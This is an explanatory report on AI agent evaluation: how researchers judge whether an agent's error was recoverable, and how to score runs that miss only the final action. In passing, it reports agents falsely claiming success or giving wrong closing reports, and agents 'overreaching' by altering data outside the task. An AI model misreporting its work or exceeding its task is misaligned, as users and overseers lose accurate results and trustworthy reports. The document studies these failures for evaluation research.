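# Recoverable and unrecoverable errors in AI agent evaluations, and how to score a missed final action

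## What is a terminal action, and how can a run fail at the last step?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a simulated phone. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks in a controlled environment and checking the results. They call an error recoverable if success is still possible after it and unrecoverable if it is not, though they differ on what "possible" should mean. For example, an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and open the right one, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file usually cannot get it back.

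A mistake at the end of a task is hard to classify as recoverable or unrecoverable. An agent may fill in a booking form correctly and then stop without pressing the submit button. Only one action is missing, but the attempt is over and counts as a failure.

### The agent loop

A run is the sequence of actions an agent takes in one attempt at a task, together with the observations it receives in return. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes a run in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, known as the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final response or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds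 of tool calls, and it ends when the model returns a message to the user with no tool call in it.

That message may be a single line announcing that a file now exists. The main product is often the code the agent wrote on the user's machine, as Bolin points out, so the work is separate from the message that ends it.

Agents that operate graphical software go through the same loop with screenshots. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) provides a simulated iPhone and 133 tasks for agents to carry out on it. The phone has 26 apps containing the linked messages, payments and travel records of one fictional person. At each step, the harness sends the model a screenshot, carries out the action the model chooses, and takes the next screenshot. In the basic setting, the model can tap a point on the screen, type, swipe, return to the home screen, wait, or stop.

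An iOSWorld run ends when the agent issues "stop" or has used 50 steps. This upper limit, the step budget, varies between benchmarks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows 40 actions and adds a time limit of 10 to 20 minutes. The amount of work in a step also varies. In *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science tasks, agents typically need 35 to 42 steps when they click through graphical programs and 1 to 4 when they write code, because each step of code is a complete script. A run that ends one step short may therefore be missing a single click or a whole script.

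After the run ends, an evaluator (a program, another model or a person) decides whether it succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of the run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

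Yin and colleagues use a program to score these outcomes. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs on seven websites that they host themselves, so the program can compare the changes in a site's data with the changes the task required. iOSWorld instead uses a language model, which passes or fails each run based on the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. The model agreed with human annotators on 89% of 128 runs. Both benchmarks report a pass rate and also compute partial credit. A run that misses only one action lowers the pass rate as much as a run that makes no progress.

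### Two kinds of terminal action

The terminal action is the last action a task requires. The term covers two different acts, and an agent can perform either one without the other.

A terminal action is the act that ends a run. Its form depends on the harness, and can be a plain message in Codex, a "stop" in iOSWorld, or a "done" in OLLA. OLLA is the screen-reader-friendly agent tested in *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). A bare closing act only signals to the harness that no more actions are coming, and changes nothing in the user's files or accounts.

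A terminal action can also be the last change that the task requires in the environment, such as pressing "Save", "Send" or "Confirm". Many programs collect a user's choices over several screens and apply them only when the user presses the final button.

Kodandaram and colleagues recorded a clear case of each. In an Excel run, the agent created a new sheet but failed to emit "done". It kept activating the new-sheet control, leaving the user with the requested sheet and extra ones. In Word, a user wanted to save a file as a PDF. The agent found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final "Save" button, so the user got no PDF.

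It is possible to measure the two acts separately. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, did this with VIGIL, a framework that places agents in simulated houses and gives them tasks such as turning on a lamp. The agent sees only the view from its own position and receives no signal that an action has worked. It must end the run with a report that states the result, for example "success", "on" or "closed". Each run then gets two scores:

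- W is 1 if the house is in the required state when the run ends, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 only if W is 1, the last action was a report, and the report matches the actual state of the house.

Averaged over many runs, W − B is the share of runs in which the house was in the required state but the agent did not close the run correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 ended with the house in the required state in 40.4% of 1,000 runs and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. Most of the difference in B came from how InternVL3.5-38B ended its runs, yet B alone would make that model look less than half as good at household tasks.

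When a task asks only for information, the two kinds of terminal action are the same action. If the agent has to find out whether a lamp is on, it doesn't need to change anything in the room. Its report ends the run and is the only result the task requires.

### Four ways to fail at the end

An agent can run out of steps before it closes the run. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that turns on the lamp, as instructed, and then keeps navigating around the house. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it used up its step budget without a report, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation. When agents closed a run correctly, they did so on average within one or two steps of reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that agents typically fail to close because they drift after reaching the goal, and that a shortage of steps near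 the limit explains little of the problem.

The budget can also run out when more than the terminal action remains. In one iOSWorld run, the agent completed three of four subtasks, in apps for travel, rides and alarms, but reached step 50 before sending the chat message that the fourth required. Sending it would have taken several more actions, so this is an ordinary unfinished task. In a missed terminal action, in the strict sense, the agent has done everything required except the terminal action.

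An agent can also fail by ending the run before it makes the last required change. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), which compares agents that work through screens with agents that work through commands, lists missed confirmation steps and premature endings among the recurring errors of the screen-based agents. Ending a run too early is very common. In *MatToolBench*, 40–70% of the runs on graphical software that agents ended themselves had failed. The range was 54–85% for the six main browser agents in BreakingWeb, which were tested on websites that the researchers had altered to make the tasks harder. These percentages include every failed run that the agent ended itself, however much was missing or wrong, so runs that missed a single action are only part of them.

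One BreakingWeb case is borderline. The agent, running on Gemini-3.1-Pro, submitted a return for an online order. The researchers had set up the network to send back a forged success response, so the website recorded nothing. The agent declared the run finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. An evaluator that checks only the outcome cannot distinguish this run from one in which the agent never submitted the return.

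The closing report can be wrong. VIGIL includes tasks in which the agent only has to state an object's condition, such as whether it is on or off. Nine of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely had W scores above 80% on these tasks, because the object was already in its final state when the run began. Their B scores were about 5 to 31 percentage points lower, a gap that includes missing reports as well as wrong ones. GPT-5.4, for example, had a W score of 92.8% and a B score of 72.0%. A false report does not always mean that the run failed at the last step, though. Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came from agents that had made no progress on the task, so those agents had failed long before the end.

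Finally, the last action can do damage. The agent that added extra Excel sheets already had a correct result, but it missed the closing action, which was to stop, and spoiled the result by continuing. Yin and colleagues use "overreach" for runs in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone. Overreach accounted for 18% of the classified failures of their six main agents. Their classification does not record when the forbidden change happened, so in an unknown share of these runs the damage came earlier in the run.

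### Omitting an act and committing a wrong one

BreakingWeb's scoring rule gives a precise way to sort these failures. Each task has positive obligations, which are changes the agent must make, and invariants, which are parts of the data it must not modify. One task asks the agent to mark five unread invoice emails as read. The agent fails by omission if it marks only four of them, and it fails by breaking an invariant if it marks all five and one unrelated message.

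An agent that runs out of steps before the final action, or stops without pressing the last button, has made an error of omission. A wrong report or a damaging final action is an error of commission. An omission is easier to repair than a damaging action because the environment is still one action short of success. Repairing a damaging action means reversing it first, which may take many steps or be impossible.

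An agent that stops early both omits the button press and issues a "stop", which the harness treats as final.

### The ride request

Jang and colleagues describe such a run in the appendix to *iOSWorld*. The agent was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, and it was using CityRide, an imitation of a ride-hailing app like Uber. It reached the final "Request" button and correctly reported the fare and estimated time of arrival, but stopped without pressing the button, so the app booked no ride. The agent had used 8 of its 50 available steps.

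The run scored 0.80. The *iOSWorld* code calculates this score as the fraction of criteria the agent satisfied in the task's rubric, a checklist of things the agent has to do. Rubrics have between 4 and 13 criteria, so the agent must have satisfied four out of five or eight out of ten. A task counts as passed only if the agent satisfies every criterion, so this run failed.

The agent scored 0.80 even though the user did not get a ride, because the criteria all have the same weight and many of them cover preparatory steps. Similarly, the rubric for setting an alarm gives as much credit for opening the right tab as for setting the right time. The score also comes from a language model, whose verdicts on criteria about sending, submitting or confirming differed from those of human annotators in 11.8% of cases on another model's runs. In this run, though, the score fits the description of what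 the agent did.

It is unclear why GPT-5.4 stopped. Jang and colleagues instruct agents to stop when the task is complete and to put any requested information in the final message, so the agent may have thought that reporting the fare and arrival time completed the task. It may also have avoided an action that would cost the user money. Some users would want that. One participant in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues asked for an agent that checks with the user "before clicking something important". In Codex, the agent can end with a question and the loop starts again when the user answers, but in iOSWorld nobody answers, so the run ends.

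It is unclear whether the error was recoverable. The agent was one tap from success, had most of its budget left and had broken nothing. But it ended the run itself, and the recorded run contains no recovery. We also can't tell from a single recorded attempt whether GPT-5.4 would have pressed "Request" if someone had resumed the run at that screen. The answer may also depend on whether we go by the judgement of the designers who made "stop" final or that of a researcher who sees the button still there in the last screenshot.

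## What makes an error recoverable?

Researchers use four main tests to decide whether an agent could still have succeeded after an error. The tests can give different results for the same run, because "could" may refer to what this agent did, what it was likely to do, or what any agent might have done.

In an invented coding run, an agent has 30 steps to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. At step 10 it edits the wrong one of two files with similar names. It spends steps 11 to 29 running tests and making more changes to that file, then submits its work at step 30. The bug is still there, so the run fails. Throughout steps 11 to 29, the repair would have taken four actions: restore the wrong file, open the right one, edit it and submit.

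### Observed recovery

The simplest test is to read the record of the run and see whether the agent recovered. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 170 failed runs in 11 task settings, from customer service to web research. They looked for the critical failure in each run, defined as "the first unrecoverable failure by any agent" (some of the systems had several agents working together).

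Their annotators first read each run step by step and marked every failure, including those the agent later corrected. A failure was any point at which the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome, such as an invalid tool call or a breach of the customer service policy. For each failure, they noted the step number, a short description and the reason. They then picked out the critical failure, which was the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover. Annotating a run took 20 to 24 minutes on average.

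Marking every failure first is useful because failed runs usually contain several. The 170 runs included 44 from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, read files and run code. Those 44 contained 295 failures. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated 50 failed runs from two existing datasets and found 381 errors, with one critical error in each run. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 went unrepaired but did no harm. In one, an agent counted four search results as two, but nothing it did later depended on the number.

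In this test, recovering from an error has to mean fixing the error itself. All of these runs failed, so if recovery meant completing the task, no agent would have recovered and the first error in each run would always be the critical one. *When to Intervene?* (2026) defines self-recovery as resolving the local error without outside help, whether or not the agent completes the task. For example, an agent on a travel website may select the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It has recovered once it selects the right field, even if it never books the trip.

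In the coding run, the agent never went back to the right file, so an annotator would mark step 10 as the critical failure and call the error unrecoverable.

This test is limited because a single run shows only what the agent did, not what else it could have done. If the same agent had made the same edit in another attempt and noticed it at step 15, the error would count as recovered. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, calls such errors "only empirically unrecoverable" because the researchers saw no recovery but do not know that it was impossible.

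Barke and colleagues go further than this in one of their examples, in which Magentic-One had to get information from a PDF paper. The browsing agent failed to retrieve the paper, so the orchestrator turned to the file-reading agent, and the annotators counted the earlier failures as recovered. At step 33, the file-reading agent downloaded a file to one location and then tried to open a nonexistent file at another. Barke and colleagues marked this step as critical and wrote that it made recovery impossible. But if the download was intact, the agent could have listed the folder's contents and opened the file. The run shows that the agent did not do this, which does not establish that recovery was impossible.

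Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs and agreed closely, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that they read the records in the same way, but it does not establish whether an error was recoverable, because that depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Replacement

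The Magentic-One run came from Who&When (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Its label for that run is step 3, where the browsing agent first had trouble accessing the documents. That is 30 steps before the failure that Barke and colleagues marked, partly because Who&When uses a different test.

Zhang and colleagues look for the decisive error, an error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *CORRECT* (2025) writes this as a formula. Let R be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, let τ be the recorded run, and let τ[k] be the same run with a correct step in place of step k. Step k is a decisive error if R(τ) = 0 and R(τ[k]) = 1. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

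The formula does not specify what happens after step k. Keeping the agent's later actions unchanged would make little sense. With a correct edit at step 10 of the coding run, the tests would pass, but the agent would still spend 19 steps reacting to test failures that no longer occurred. Qi and colleagues specify what happens next in their version of the definition, which replaces the action with a correct one, leaves all earlier steps unchanged, and allows "the remainder of the trajectory to unfold correctly".

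Under this definition, the edit at step 10 is decisive, because an agent that edited the right file and made no further mistakes would have fixed the bug. Step 3 of the Magentic-One run is also decisive, even though the orchestrator later found another way to get the paper. If the browsing agent had retrieved the paper and everything afterwards had gone well, the run would have succeeded.

If we assume that the agent does everything right after an error is corrected, any error counts as decisive as long as success is still within reach. The earliest decisive error in a solvable task is therefore the first error if we take the definition literally, even if the agent repaired it one step later. The annotators who worked for Qi and colleagues instead separated mistakes that the agent later repaired from mistakes responsible for the failure. In practice, they considered both whether correcting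 a mistake would lead to success and whether the agent recovered from it.

Some researchers let a real agent finish the run instead of assuming a perfect agent. *ReCast* (2026) re-executes the run from the corrected action and counts the error as decisive only if the new run succeeds. *HPFA* (2026) uses a similar definition for reasoning problems. It keeps the steps before the error, replaces the erroneous step, and has the model generate the rest again. The root cause is the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct answer.

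These versions are more demanding, since the agent may fail again later for an unrelated reason. Their results also depend on chance, because both the language model and its environment can behave differently on each run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured the environment's contribution. They took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then continued from each snapshot with a fixed program in place of a model. The continuations diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The divergence disappeared once the snapshots also recorded the position in the random number sequence. The final scores were the same in every case, but a model might have reacted differently to the changed tool failures.

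Often nobody executes the run with the error corrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that several methods define the decisive error by what would happen if it were replaced, but then have a model read the record and judge the outcome. AgentLocate, for example, states that its judge "does not execute" the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who only reads a transcript cannot distinguish an error that caused the failure from one that merely accompanied it. Among the exceptions, Who&When Pro replayed runs and inserted a single error into each, producing 12,326 labels based on executed runs.

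The definition has also become looser as researchers have restated it. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, cite Zhang and colleagues but define the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure. Their definition no longer involves replacing anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two ideas, using "origin" for the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure, and "decisive step" for the step whose correction would have avoided it. If the coding agent chose the wrong file because it misread a search result at step 6, the origin would be step 6, but an annotator looking for something to correct might still choose the edit at step 10.

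More importantly, replacing an error tests only whether it mattered, and an error can matter and still be recoverable. *CORRECT* describes decisive errors as ones that make success impossible, but its formula requires only that the run would have succeeded without them. The edit at step 10 satisfies the formula, even though the agent had 20 steps left after it and needed only four.

### Remaining budget

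Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, define recoverability by what is still possible after the error. They train small web agents by having a stronger model rewrite each failed run from the point where it went wrong. If the stronger model starts too early, it rewrites some steps it could have kept, and if it starts too late, the small agent learns to imitate the steps that ruined the run.

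In a run with a budget of T steps, the value ν_t after the first t actions is 1 if some sequence of actions within the remaining T − t steps leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The agent that made the error does not have to be capable of finding that sequence.

In the coding run, T is 30 and the repair takes four steps. After step 10 there are 20 steps left, so ν_10 = 1 and the error is recoverable. The value is still 1 after step 26, when exactly four steps are left. At step 27 the agent runs the tests once more, which leaves three steps, so ν_27 = 0. Step 27 is therefore the first fatal step, although running the tests did no harm other than using a step the repair needed.

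Ishmam and Marino prove that every failed run of a solvable task has exactly one first fatal step. They make four assumptions:

- The budget is finite, and if the agent closes the run early, the result is final.
- The environment is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same result.
- The evaluator gives a single reward of 1 or 0 when the run ends.
- The task is solvable within the budget, so ν_0 = 1.

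The proof first shows that an unrecoverable run stays unrecoverable. If ν_{t+1} = 1, then some sequence of at most T − t − 1 actions leads to success from the state after step t + 1. Adding the agent's action at step t + 1 to the front of this sequence gives one of at most T − t actions. Because the environment is deterministic, this longer sequence leads from the state after step t through the same next state to the same success. So ν_t = 1 as well, and ν can never change from 0 to 1.

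By assumption, ν is 1 at the start of the run. It is 0 at the end because the agent has either used up its budget and can take no more actions, or closed the run early and made the failure final. Since ν is always 0 or 1 and never rises, it must fall exactly once. The step at which it falls is the first fatal step, t*.

The agent therefore had a better option at t*. Since ν was 1 just before that step, a successful sequence of actions was available, and taking its first action would have kept success possible.

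The result depends on each assumption. Without a finite budget, an agent could rerun its tests forever and no step would be fatal. On a live website, refreshing a page might bring back an option that had disappeared, so ν could rise again. Ishmam and Marino suggest then defining ν as the highest achievable probability of success and counting the run as lost when ν falls below a threshold. If a task is impossible from the start, the formula gives step 1 as the fatal step even though the agent did nothing wrong there. If the evaluator awards partial credit, someone first has to decide which scores count as success.

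Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how much the number of unrecoverable errors depends on the step budget and on whether ending a run is final. They studied agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, and looked for a step that made the goal unreachable. They set no limit on further steps and did not treat stopping as final, so an agent that simply gave up had left the goal reachable, and its run had no such step. Under Ishmam and Marino's assumptions, every failed run has such a step, but Naagarajan and Streif found one in only 66 of 596 failed runs (11%), about 2% of those in retail and nearly 40% of those in airline tasks.

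Even the 66 may include some repairable errors. Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the benchmark's reference actions, which are one correct way of doing the task, could still produce the required database after each change the agent made. They did not search for other sequences of actions. An agent that booked the wrong flight might have been able to cancel it first and then make the right booking, but the reference actions would not include a cancellation.

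It is generally much easier to show that ν is 1 than that it is 0. One working sequence is enough to show that a state is recoverable, but showing that it is unrecoverable requires ruling out every sequence that fits in the budget.

The definition can also be too generous, because it counts a sequence even if an agent could find it only by guessing. If a task asks for a confirmation code, some possible message to the user contains the right code, whether or not the agent has seen it. So under the literal definition, ν stays at 1 until the agent gives a wrong answer or has no steps left to answer. Few people would call an agent's position recoverable if it had one step left and didn't know the code.

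Finally, Ishmam and Marino note that the first fatal step need not be the root cause that a person would name, which might be a page the agent misread three steps earlier. Their own instructions blur this distinction by asking the stronger model for the earliest step that "set the trajectory on the path to failure". In the coding run, that is naturally step 10, not step 27. This probably helps explain why the model's answer came before the first fatal step in 93% of the 200 failures they checked.

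### The chance that this agent succeeds

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a prefix value, the probability that the same agent succeeds if it resumes from a given point in the run with its history so far and its remaining steps. This value equals the agent's pass rate on the task at the start of a run and 0 at the end of a failed run.

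In symbols, V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t). Here h_t is the task and all actions and observations up to step t, π is the agent, B is the step budget, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds. Researchers estimate V by resuming the agent many times from the same point and calculating the fraction of runs that succeed.

Suppose the coding agent has a pass rate of 0.75 on its task, and V is 0.70 just before the edit at step 10 and 0.25 just after it. In a quarter of the continuations after the edit, the agent notices that the edit has no effect and finds the other file in time. The error is recoverable in the sense that the agent sometimes recovers, but it cuts the chance of success by nearly two thirds. V then declines as the steps run out, and is 0 after step 27.

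We can also use these changes to measure how much each step contributed to a failure. Over a failed run, the drops in V add up to the initial pass rate, which is 0.75 here. The edit at step 10 caused a drop of 0.45, so it accounts for 60% of the loss. A step that improves the agent's chances, as in a partial recovery, has a negative share.

In a deterministic environment, a V above 0 implies that ν is 1, since the agent can only succeed if a successful sequence exists. The reverse does not hold, and V may be close to 0 even when ν is 1, for example if an agent with 20 steps left is wrongly convinced that it has the right file. V also depends on the agent's history, while ν depends only on the environment's state and the number of steps left. If the agent wrote "the bug is in this file" in its notes at step 8, that may lower V for the rest of the run, but it does not affect ν.

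*Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's expected loss and that of an optimal recovery policy facing the same random disturbances, such as delays and malformed tool outputs. A large gap means that a better agent would have recovered more of what was lost. If the gap is small but the loss is high, even an optimal policy could have recovered little.

Researchers can also turn the agent's chance of success back into a yes-or-no test. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) starts from the state around the point where a model's reasoning began to fail, and has the model continue several times. The failure is "locally recoverable" if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, which was true of more than 20% of failed attempts. A failure is more likely to count as recoverable when researchers run more continuations. If each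 continuation has a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 34% with 8 continuations and 81% with 32.

Prefix values avoid this problem, because more continuations make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. But researchers must rebuild the exact state the agent was in, which Shen and colleagues managed for 70 of the 94 coding runs they tried. A prefix value also applies only to one agent with one budget. Shen and colleagues chose it for that reason, because they wanted to know when to stop and restart a particular agent. It is less useful for determining whether the environment was damaged beyond repair.

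### Why the tests disagree

The tests vary three things: who acts, what resources they have, and whether the starting point is before or after the error.

| Test | Who acts | Steps available | Starting point | Result for the edit at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed recovery | This agent, once | Those left in the recorded run | After the error | Unrecoverable |
| Replacement | A perfect agent, or this agent in some versions | Usually unstated | Before the error | Decisive |
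| Remaining budget | Any agent | T − t | After the error | Recoverable until step 27 |
| Prefix value | This agent, many times | B − t | After the error | 25% chance of success |

Which agent acts after the error matters most when models improve. A stronger model might notice the wrong file at once, which would raise the prefix value after step 10 and make an observed recovery more likely, but ν would stay the same. So when researchers call an error unrecoverable because their agent did not or could not repair it, the claim may not hold for the next model, even on the same task.

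The benchmark's designers choose the number of steps. With a budget of 40 instead of 30, an agent that kept rerunning its tests would reach its first fatal step at step 37. Because the budget is limited, an agent can also repair an error and still fail because of it. For example, the coding agent might have a second bug to fix, notice its wrong edit at step 25 and correct it, but then have too few steps left for the other bug. An annotator looking for observed recovery would see a repaired error. Qi and colleagues call this "budget debt", and keep a repaired error as a candidate cause of the failure if the repair came after the error had taken up more than half of the run.

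Where a test starts determines whether it measures the harm an error did or whether the error could be repaired. The edit at step 10 was decisive, but the agent could still have repaired it. An error can also be fatal without being decisive when researchers let the same agent finish the run. The test run at step 27 was fatal because it left too few steps for the repair. But if someone had restored the wrongly edited file for the agent at that step, the agent would probably still have failed, because it would have had to find the right file, fix it and submit without wasting an action.

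Researchers can measure both the harm an error does and the agent's chance of recovering from it by estimating prefix values, the probability of success from a given point in the run, before and after the error. The edit lowered this probability from 0.70 to 0.25, so the agent still had a 25% chance of recovering.

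## Is a single missed terminal action a recoverable error?

A single missed terminal action is usually an error that the agent could have avoided but can no longer repair. Success was still possible just before the last step, but the agent can't go back once it has used that step on something else or ended the run. The research literature does not seem to have a named rule for this case, so we have to apply the general tests.

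### Actions needed and steps left

In a deterministic environment, let d be the fewest actions needed to succeed from the current state, and r the number of steps left. If no sequence of actions leads to success, d is infinite. The run is recoverable exactly when d ≤ r.

This follows from Ishmam and Marino's remaining-budget test, in which a state is recoverable if some successful sequence of actions fits within the r steps left. If the shortest successful sequence takes d ≤ r steps, it fits. If d > r, none fits, because every other successful sequence is at least as long.

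The difference r − d is the number of steps the agent can waste and still succeed. Every action lowers r by 1 and d by at most 1, since a larger drop in d would mean that a shorter route had already existed. The difference therefore never rises. A useful action leaves it unchanged, a useless but harmless one lowers it by 1, and a harmful one lowers it by more.

In the coding run from the previous section, the agent could waste 16 steps after its wrong edit and still succeed, but it wasted a seventeenth, which made success impossible.

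With one action missing and one step left, d and r are both 1, so the run is recoverable, but the agent must use that step to take the missing action to succeed. If it does anything else, r falls to 0 while d is still at least 1, and the run becomes unrecoverable.

The harness and the scoring rule determine what counts towards d. In VIGIL, the simulated houses of Chen and colleagues, an agent that has turned on the lamp still has to report, so d is 1. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, scores the final state even if the agent never calls "finish", so d is 0 as soon as the work is complete.

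An agent can also fail a run with many steps left if it cannot continue after its closing action. When GPT-5.4 stopped at the "Request" button in the ride-hailing app, d rose from two actions (a tap and a closing message) to infinity, although 42 of the 50 steps remained.

If the environment is not deterministic, meeting the condition does not guarantee success. Suppose a "Confirm" button fails to register one press in five. An agent with one step left then has at most an 80% chance of success, even if it presses the button.

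### Avoidable before the step, repairable after it

An error is avoidable if success within the budget was possible immediately before it, and repairable if success is still possible immediately after it. If an agent has one step left and misses the final action, the error is avoidable but not repairable.

The replacement test and the remaining-budget test give different results for this error, and both are correct because the tests apply to different moments. The replacement test shows that the error was avoidable, because the agent would have succeeded if it had taken the missing action instead of its actual last action. The remaining-budget test, applied after that step, shows that the agent can no longer repair the error.

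This difference is easy to miss because people use "recoverable" for both states. Someone who calls the ride request recoverable is describing the state before the agent stopped, and someone who calls it unrecoverable is describing the state afterwards. Ishmam and Marino define "recoverable" as a property of states. An error lies between two states, so calling it recoverable requires choosing which one to describe.

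Every first fatal step is avoidable but not repairable, wherever it comes in the run. Most errors leave the agent some time to repair them, as the wrong edit in the coding run did. But when an agent has one action missing and one step left, failing to take that action is immediately irreparable.

The replacement test is simpler at the end of a run than in the middle. If the replacement action completes the task, no actions follow it, so it doesn't matter whether we assume a perfect agent or the original agent finishes the run.

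It can be harder to say when the agent made the error, because an omission doesn't happen at an obvious step. Suppose a VIGIL agent has a budget of 25 steps, turns on the lamp at step 12, and then wanders around the house without reporting until the budget runs out. A correct report at any step from 13 to 25 would have produced a success. The first fatal step is 25, but the agent passed up 13 chances to report. This is a last-step error only in the sense that step 25 was the last of those chances.

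Ishmam and Marino had the same problem when they checked a model's answers about where 200 web runs had failed. The model's answer matched the first fatal step exactly in 7% of runs, and matched the step where the agent entered a loop it never left in about a quarter.

### Five endings under the four tests

The table below applies the tests to five ways a run can end. In the replacement column, only the agent's last action changes.

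| How the run ended | Observed recovery | Replacement | Remaining budget | Prefix value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work was complete, but the budget ran out before the agent reported | Unrecoverable | Decisive | Recoverable before the last step, unrecoverable after it | 0 after the last step |
| The agent stopped at the "Request" button after 8 of 50 steps | Unrecoverable | Decisive | Recoverable before the stop, unrecoverable after it | 0 after the stop |
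| The agent gave a wrong final report | Unrecoverable | Decisive | Recoverable before the report, unrecoverable after it | 0 after the report |
| The agent used its last step to pay the wrong person | Unrecoverable | Decisive | Recoverable before the payment, unrecoverable after it | 0 after the payment |
| Two actions were missing with one step left | Unrecoverable | Not decisive | Unrecoverable before and after the last step | 0 before and after the last step |

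Observed recovery classifies all five cases the same way because every run failed and no agent corrected its error. The prefix value is also 0 at the end of all five runs, but in the first four cases it could be anything from 0 to 1 before the last action.

If the agent still needs two actions (d = 2) but has one step left (r = 1), the run is an ordinary unfinished task. Changing the last action would not have saved it. The agent failed earlier, by wasting a step or making a mistake that took too long to repair.

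The verdicts after the last action also depend on the harness, which could grant one more step or cancel the agent's closing action and let the agent use its remaining steps. The next table shows how each change affects the remaining-budget verdict.

| How the run ended | One more step, closed runs stay closed | Run reopened, no extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| No report before the budget ran out | Recoverable | Unrecoverable, since no steps are left |
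| Stopped at the "Request" button | Unrecoverable | Recoverable, with 42 steps left |
| Wrong final report | Unrecoverable | Recoverable if a step is left and a new report can replace the old one |
| Payment to the wrong person | Unrecoverable | Unrecoverable, since no steps are left |
| Two actions missing with one step left | Recoverable if the agent used its last step on one of them | Unrecoverable, since no steps are left |

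One extra step fixes only the missing report, because the ride request already had plenty of steps, and reopening fixes only the ride request. A wrong report on the last step would need both changes.

The payment stays unrecoverable under either change because it has already altered the environment. If the app can't reverse payments, extra steps won't help. If it can, the agent still needs at least two actions, one to cancel the payment and one to pay the right person. Qi and colleagues treat a similar error, submitting a wrong order, as an irreversible change when they trace which mistakes contributed to a failure.

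The other tests respond differently. The replacement verdicts on the first four endings stay the same, because they depend on what was possible before the error. If two actions were missing, an extra step granted in advance would leave two steps for them, so a wrong action at that point would become decisive. Observed recovery changes only if the agent uses its new opportunity. The prefix value can rise above 0 but may not rise by much, because an agent that has wandered around a house for 13 steps may well keep wandering.

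Reopening a run can also tell the agent that its answer was wrong. If a harness reopens only failed runs, an agent that reported a lamp as "off" can infer that the lamp is on. A success after reopening would not mean that the agent could have corrected itself unaided.

Shen and colleagues tested a larger extension. They resumed a coding agent in ten failed runs with the full budget of 100 steps, instead of only the steps it had left, and looked for the step with the largest drop in its chance of success. With the full budget, this step came later in four of the ten runs and never came earlier. In two runs it moved to the last step, because the agent could still have succeeded from late in the run with more steps. For a second, weaker agent, which often ran out of steps, the largest drop came later in all ten runs. The estimates are rough, with eight attempts per point, but they suggest that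 the budget accounts for some losses that might otherwise look like reasoning failures.

The effect also varies by task. Jang and colleagues calculated what iOSWorld pass rates would have been at different step limits. Given screenshots and a text description of the screen, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 17% of the memory tasks by step 30 and 54% by step 50. Pass rates on single-app tasks stopped improving by about step 20. A 30-step limit would therefore have cut off many memory runs that later passed, but very few such single-app runs.

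### Is it "only one action"?

A missed terminal action can seem like a minor error because the agent had almost finished the task. In the ride-hailing app, the user could finish it by tapping the button.

Some failures at the end of a run have a superficial cause. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports runs on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. Some of its tasks require an action and no answer, but the prompt did not explain this clearly. Many agents did the work correctly and then submitted a report, which automatically failed the task. This accounted for failures on 14.9% of tasks. In other experiments with a clearer description of the environment, only 1 of 1,251 agents made the mistake. The agents that failed this way had misunderstood the submission procedure, so their failures provide little evidence of how well they could do the tasks.

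But an agent may also miss an action because it has misunderstood the task. Kodandaram and colleagues argue that the agent that never clicked "Save" when exporting a PDF had found the right path but didn't recognise which step would make its choice take effect. If the agent believed that selecting "PDF" had already created the file, an extra step would not have helped, because it would have thought the task was finished.

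An agent can also forget part of the instruction. In the same study, agents asked to change a font to Arial and its size to 14 sometimes changed only the font. Such failures made up 22.4% of 2,148 partly completed attempts. The remaining work may take only one or two actions, but an agent that has forgotten the size has no reason to do it.

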